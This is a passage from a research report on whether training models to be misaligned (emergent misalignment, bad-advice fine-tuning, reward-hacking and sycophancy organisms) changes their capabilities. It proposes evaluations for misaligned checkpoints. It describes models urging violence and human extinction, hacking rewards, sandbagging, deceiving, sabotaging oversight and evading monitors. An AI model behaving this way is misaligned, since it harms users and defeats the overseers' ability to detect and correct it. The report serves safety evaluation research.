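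Other training data add very little knowledge. A model's own answers contain nothing it couldn't already produce. Examples that teach a tone, a format or a willingness to comply mostly change behaviour. A reward that only marks an answer right or wrong carries at most one bit, so 10,000 marked attempts provide at most about 1.25 kilobytes of information, less than a page of text. Any large gain from such rewards therefore builds mainly on what the model can already do, and an assessor can look for that gain in advance by running the same kind of training.

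False information is harder to classify. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models on deliberately false documents about biological threats, hoping to reduce the models' knowledge further, but their scores on the biology tests often rose. The researchers suspect that the documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better, without teaching them correct biology. Training on six thousand examples of bad car advice is unlikely to improve a model's guesses about virology, but a model trained on bad medical or biological advice could score higher than its base model on a hazardous-knowledge test. Evaluators would then have to find out whether it had learned anything useful.

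## What training a model to be misaligned does to its capabilities

Researchers who study misalignment deliberately train models to behave badly by putting wrong or harmful answers in their training data. The resulting models are called misaligned model organisms because they serve the same purpose as the mice and fruit flies that biologists breed for experiments. A finding that dangerous capabilities are below the threshold matters more for these models than for most derivatives, because nobody can rely on them to behave well.

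### How narrow training makes a model misbehave broadly

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 requests for Python code, paired with answers that contained security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It suggested violence as a way to get money quickly and argued for wiping out humanity. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open coding model.

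The effect did not appear in models trained on secure code, or in models trained on the same insecure code when the user asked for it for an educational purpose. The educational examples contain the same flaws as the original insecure ones, so both sets should teach a model roughly as much about insecure software, but only the original set made the model misaligned.

Turner and colleagues (2025) built cleaner model organisms by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. The misalignment appeared across model families and sizes, even when they trained only a single rank-1 adapter, the smallest kind. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three organisms of these types on 168 questions outside their training subjects and found that 27% to 35% of their answers were misaligned.

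Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *School of Reward Hacks*, trained models on only about 1,000 examples of reward hacking, in which a model exploits weaknesses in the grading instead of doing the task well. The tasks were harmless, but the trained models misbehaved in other ways too. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) used about 1,000 examples to make a model hack rewards and only about 20 to make it sycophantic, meaning that it tells users what they want to hear.

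Such small training runs are unlikely to teach a model much, but they could still unlock abilities it already has. Checking this requires measuring the model's abilities before and after training.

### General ability before and after

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) report the largest set of measurements in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They fine-tuned each of eight open models, with 4 billion to 70 billion parameters, on each of 13 datasets that other researchers had used to cause misalignment. They tested the 104 resulting models on ARC-Challenge (multiple-choice science questions), GSM8K (school mathematics) and IFEval (instructions that a program can check, such as a required format).

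The table shows the change in percentage points, averaged over the eight models, for seven of the datasets.

| Training data | Examples | ARC-Challenge | GSM8K | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 6,000 | −0.4 | −2.6 | −0.6 |
| Bad car advice | 6,000 | −0.2 | −3.6 | +1.8 |
| Bad financial advice | 6,000 | −4.1 | −4.6 | −0.8 |
| Bad legal advice | 6,000 | −10.6 | −5.6 | −0.3 |
| Bad medical advice | about 10,000 | −4.4 | +1.5 | −0.2 |
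| Openly malicious answers | about 4,700 | −4.1 | −6.1 | +0.4 |
| Wrong mathematics | about 8,000 | −0.3 | −22.6 | +0.7 |

None of the 13 datasets raised the average score on any test by more than 1.9 points, and most lowered it slightly. Wang and colleagues created the bad car advice data for their experiments on GPT-4o. The open models trained on it stayed about as capable as before, and GPT-4o probably did too.

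The first row is weaker evidence than it looks, because insecure code barely misaligned these models. Their average rate of misaligned answers to the eight questions used by Betley and colleagues was zero. This is consistent with *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), which reports that, in the Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 families, insecure code causes emergent misalignment only in the coding versions. The rows for bad advice are better evidence of what happens to ability in models that do become misaligned.

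Domingues and colleagues also trained control models on good answers to the same questions, for every dataset except insecure code. The misaligned models lost 1.4 points of general ability on average, while the controls gained 0.1. The small loss therefore came from the bad answers rather than from fine-tuning on those subjects.

Individual models varied more. Ministral-3-14B became the most misaligned and lost the most ability, 6.7 points. Gemma-3-4B lost 5.9 points, though it became only moderately misaligned. The other six models changed by no more than 1.7 points.

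Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, reached a similar result with less harmful data. They had Qwen3.6-27B write wrong answers to questions about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports, then rewrite them several times to make them worse. They sorted the answers by how wrong they were and fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each group. Among the copies trained on mathematics errors, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% for the mildest errors to over 60% for the worst. Scores on MMLU, the broad test of knowledge, fell modestly in some of the copies trained on trivia errors and otherwise stayed about the same.

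*SoK* (2025) describes a similar split in programming. After fine-tuning on data that contained no code, models wrote less secure programs that still worked.

### Wrong answers without lost knowledge

The 22.6-point fall in school mathematics could mean that the models forgot how to solve the problems or that they learned to give wrong answers. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues found evidence for the second explanation. Their fine-tuned models gave wrong answers to open questions but still assigned the true answer a higher probability when offered several options.

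Their other measurement, from a truthfulness probe, is less clear. The probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal signals and estimates whether the model represents a statement as true. The worse the training answers were, the less well the probe could tell them from correct ones. So the training had altered something inside the model, but the correct answers were still recoverable.

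This is a problem for anyone who tests a misaligned derivative directly. A model that has learned to give bad advice may also give bad answers in a biology test, so the assessor would underestimate its capabilities, as people without the password did with Greenblatt and colleagues' locked models. The misalignment may also be easy to remove. Wang and colleagues found that training on 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment that insecure code had caused in GPT-4o. They measured behaviour rather than accuracy, but a model that stops behaving badly may well start answering correctly again.

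The base model's score avoids this problem because the assessor measured it before anyone trained the model to mislead people. If the misalignment training was short and used little compute, an honest and thorough test of the base model may be better evidence of what the misaligned version can do than a careless test of that version.

### Coherence is not capability

Most studies of emergent misalignment report coherence, which is easy to mistake for a measure of ability. An AI judge rates each answer from 0 to 100 on whether it makes sense as a reply to the question. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) uses the usual cutoff, discarding answers that score 50 or below. Researchers do this to exclude models that fine-tuning has broken, since gibberish isn't evidence of bad intentions. For the same reason, when Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to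 misalign o3-mini, a reasoning model, they chose the latest saved copy with less than 5% incoherent answers.

In the experiments by Domingues and colleagues, coherence and ability often did not change together. Qwen3-8B's share of coherent answers fell by 26.5 points, while its average on the three ability tests rose by 1.0. Gemma-3-12B's coherence fell by 14.2 points, while its ability rose by 1.3. An assessor who saw only the coherence scores would have thought both models had become much less capable.

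High coherence doesn't guarantee ability either. A laboratory protocol can be coherent but give the wrong temperature, and an explanation of a cyberattack can be coherent even if the attack wouldn't work. GPT-4o was a fluent assistant before anyone misaligned it, and it still failed OpenAI's autonomy trials.

### How often misaligned models help with harmful requests

A model can be misaligned and still refuse many harmful requests, or comply with nearly all of them without being broadly misaligned. Wang and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained to refuse. It gave misaligned answers 7% of the time, but only in a few narrow areas, such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user. Fine-tuning it on bad advice made it about as broadly misaligned as the same fine-tuning made the ordinary model.

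In a rough comparison using Llama-3.3-70B, misalignment training increased harmful responses much less than training the model directly to comply. In Domingues and colleagues' tests, the model gave dangerous content in response to about 8% of the relevant requests before fine-tuning and about 34% after misalignment training, averaged over the datasets. In Dombrowski and colleagues' experiments, training the same model directly to comply raised its compliance with harmful biology requests from 18% to 78%. The two teams used different questions and graders, so only the large difference between the increases is informative.

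Ministral-3-14B was closer to a refusal-free variant. Its rate of dangerous content rose by 58 percentage points, to about 68%, while the rate for each of the other six models rose by 16 points or less.

Overall refusal rates hardly changed, falling by at most 6.3 points and rising in three models. However, half of the question sets tested things like factual accuracy and stereotyping, which seldom call for a refusal, so refusals of dangerous requests may have fallen more than the overall rates did.

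Training for compliance doesn't seem to raise general ability either. In *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open chat models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on harmful questions paired with compliant answers. The models averaged 74.7 on four general tests before the training and between 68.5 and 75.7 after it, depending on the method. The largest gain for any single model was 2.2 points. Zhang and colleagues suggest that such gains might come from abilities that the original safety training had suppressed, but the gains are small enough to be noise.

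If the assessor tested a good refusal-free variant, a misaligned derivative's greater compliance is not by itself a reason to doubt the verdict (see "What becomes available when a model stops refusing").

### What nobody measured

None of the studies cited here reports testing whether a model's dangerous capabilities changed when it became misaligned.

| Study | Base model | Training data | Measured before and after | Dangerous-capability test |
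|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-4o, o3-mini | Insecure code, bad advice, rewards for bad answers | Misalignment, incoherence | None in the main text |
| Domingues and colleagues | Eight open models, 4B to 70B | 13 datasets of bad answers | Science, mathematics, instructions, coherence, refusals, eight kinds of bad behaviour | None (answers about weapons graded for harmfulness) |
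| Villegas-Suarez and colleagues | Qwen3.6-27B | Wrong answers and false facts | General knowledge, misalignment | None in the main text |
| Zhang and colleagues | Four open models, 7B to 9B | Harmful questions with compliant answers | Knowledge, mathematics, reading, common sense, unsafe answers | None in the main text |

Domingues and colleagues came closest to measuring dangerous capability. They asked their models 400 questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the share of harmful answers rose by up to 16 percentage points. But their AI judges rated whether an answer contained harmful information without checking it against a correct answer, so an invented recipe that would never work could count as harmful. The judges were also unreliable on this subject. Their agreement with a human grader was only 0.30, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the sample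 was so small that the true figure could be zero.

The researchers already had most of what they needed for a better measurement. Of the 400 questions, 307 came from WMDP, the multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, with the options removed so that the models would write free answers. Scoring the models on the original multiple-choice versions before and after fine-tuning would have given a rough measure of dangerous knowledge for all 104 derivatives with very little extra work.

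Their general tests may also understate what the models can do. Four of the eight models have a reasoning mode, which the researchers switched off to keep the comparison fair but which an attacker would leave on. The three tests also involve no tools or long tasks, so they can't show whether a model has become better at hacking or at working on its own.

### Which training data could matter

Without direct tests, the best guide to how misalignment training changes a model's capabilities is what the training data could have taught or unlocked. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o write insecure code and then trained it on that code, and they seem to have produced the bad advice in the same way. GPT-4o could already write everything in these examples. A small open model trained on GPT-4o's answers could learn something from them, but probably nothing dangerous.

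Examples of insecure code show a model only how to write a program with a flaw in it, though they look closer to a dangerous skill. Finding a flaw in someone else's program is much harder, and exploiting it is harder still. The examples might make a model more familiar with common mistakes, but a competent coding model already knows them.

Training on O'Brien and colleagues' false documents improved a model's guesses about biology, and training on bad medical advice might do the same. However, the models that Domingues and colleagues trained on bad medical advice did worse on general science questions. This is only mild evidence against such a gain, because general science is very different from virology.

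How training a model to reward hack affects its capabilities depends on the training method. Imitating 1,000 examples of cheating on harmless tasks gives a model little practice at anything difficult. It gets much more from reinforcement learning on real programming tasks, even if it sometimes earns its reward by cheating. To cheat, it may have to explore the test software and find weaknesses in it, which is closer to hacking than writing insecure code is. Wang and colleagues studied reward hacking on real coding tasks and found more deception and more sabotage of oversight, but no broad misalignment. Such a model organism could look fairly well behaved on the usual questions despite having had far more relevant practice than a model trained on bad car advice.

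The kinds of training most likely to change a model's dangerous-capability result are therefore uncommon in this research. They include teaching a model to attack computer systems, rewarding it for evading monitors, and having it pursue a harmful goal over hundreds of steps. Researchers have good reasons to want such models, because a misaligned agent tests safeguards more realistically than a chatbot that gives harmful advice. OpenAI's presumption in footnote 6 should not apply to models trained in these ways.

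### Two reasons to think a model won't cause harm

OpenAI treats a model's ability and its values as separate reasons to think it won't cause severe harm on its own. Besides "Lack of Autonomous Capability", a developer can claim "Value Alignment", meaning that the model applies human values even in new situations and has shown very few signs of deception or scheming. At least one claim has to hold for each plausible route to severe harm.

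Misalignment training deliberately invalidates the claim that the model's values are aligned. It probably also invalidates another claim on OpenAI's list, that the model follows instructions that rule out harm, because OpenAI counts lying to the user as evidence against that claim. The misaligned models' steady IFEval scores don't support this second claim, since a deceptive model can still format its answers correctly.

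OpenAI also accepts claims about oversight, such as that people or other AI systems can detect and stop harmful actions, and about system design, such as that the model runs in a sandbox without internet access or passwords. A research team that keeps its misaligned model in a well-built sandbox can rely on both kinds of claim. If the team publishes the weights, other people decide how to run the model, so the team can rely only on the model's lack of ability.

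A developer can't add a lack of ability to a model afterwards, as it could add a monitor. OpenAI's table of possible safeguards lists "Not applicable" for lack of ability because that claim depends entirely on evaluation. The required evidence is a test of long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out enough steps for something like a cyberattack without a human directing the work.

Many dangerous-capability tests measure how much a model helps people cause harm, rather than what it could do on its own. A model could reach OpenAI's High threshold in biology by helping novices, even if it couldn't act alone. Another model might know little biology but be good at breaking into computers and hiding its actions, and it would be more dangerous if misaligned. For a misaligned version of GPT-4o, the failed autonomy trials and the poor hacking scores are more relevant than its answers about pathogens.

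Misalignment can also undermine the evidence that a model lacks ability. OpenAI lists sandbagging, where a model performs differently in tests than in real use, as a risk that needs research. It says evaluators should either find a test method that overcomes sandbagging or assume a conservative upper bound on the model's ability. A thorough test of the well-behaved base model could supply such a bound for its misaligned versions.

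Anthropic similarly separates ability from tendencies, but the threat it considers is an AI system that people rely on heavily and that has extensive access to sensitive assets. People don't rely on a model organism in a sandbox or give it that access, so it can be badly misaligned and still pose little of this risk.

### Whether the old verdict is good enough

For the typical model organism, there is a strong case for relying on the base model's result. It is a fairly small open model or an older closed one, trained on a few thousand bad answers through a small adapter. Its general ability stays the same or falls slightly. If the base model was far below the threshold even without refusals, there is no obvious way for this training to push it over. Rerunning every dangerous-capability test on each of Domingues and colleagues' 104 derivatives would waste money.

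Most of this evidence is about school mathematics and science questions. The studies found no gain in dangerous capabilities, but they didn't look for one. Domingues and colleagues trained each model only once on each dataset, so their results don't show how much another run would have differed.

The sceptics' argument gets stronger as base models improve. A small capability gain that would not change GPT-4o's autonomy verdict could matter for a model just below the High threshold. A model like OpenAI's Astra has no below-threshold verdict in cybersecurity that could apply to a misaligned version.

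Newer models may also need heavier training before they become misaligned. The two most recent models in Domingues and colleagues' study, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, showed the least misalignment. Qwen3.8 hardly changed, though that may be because its design meant the adapters left part of its network untouched. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues had no trouble misaligning another recent model, Qwen3.6-27B. But if the usual methods stop working, researchers will probably turn to more data, longer training or reinforcement learning. The cost *b* of making the derivative would then rise, and the base model's assessment would be less likely to cover that derivative (see "When a limit on a base model is also a limit on its derivatives").

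Developers may also misalign a derivative unintentionally. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues trained models on single false facts, as a company might when it updates a model with news that contradicts what it learned earlier. The more strongly a model still represented the old fact as true, the more misaligned it became. Content filters flagged at most 2.2% of this training data, compared with at least 76% of the bad medical and financial advice. A company could therefore lose the second reason for trusting its model without noticing, and would then be relying on the first without having rechecked it.

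### Cheap tests for one checkpoint

A research team with one misaligned checkpoint (a saved copy of the model's weights) could settle much of this question with a few automated tests. Slower studies with human experts can wait, because the team only needs to know whether the misaligned model does better than its base model.

The team should compare the derivative with a refusal-free variant of the base model. It should also test a copy of the derivative fine-tuned on a few hundred examples of good answers, in case the misaligned version gives wrong answers to questions it could answer correctly. The comparison should use the highest score from either version of the derivative.

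WMDP is the easiest test to start with. The team can score its nearly 4,000 questions from the probabilities the model assigns to the answer letters, as Dombrowski and colleagues did to keep refusals out of the result, and the test should take minutes on suitable hardware. If the derivative gets 110 questions right that the base model got wrong, and 90 wrong that the base model got right, its net gain is 20 questions, or 0.5 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 0.7 points. The team could then rule out a large gain in the kind of knowledge WMDP tests.

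To compare hacking skills, the team could give both models the 40 Cybench challenges with the same tools, the same number of attempts and any reasoning mode switched on. If the derivative solves a challenge that the base model didn't, the team should give the base model more attempts before concluding that the training added a skill.

The third test should cover autonomy, because a misaligned model would need it to cause harm on its own. A few sandboxed tasks would be enough, such as setting up a working copy of the model on a new machine or completing a simple attack on a simulated network. These runs cost more, and so few can't detect a small improvement, but they can show whether a model that used to fail at the first step now completes most of the task.

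If all three results match the base model's, the team can reasonably keep the old verdict for that checkpoint, unless the base model was already close to the threshold. If one rises, the team can train a control copy on good answers to the same questions, as Domingues and colleagues did. A similar rise in the control would mean that the subject matter or the extra practice caused it, and that well-behaved derivatives trained on that subject need testing too.
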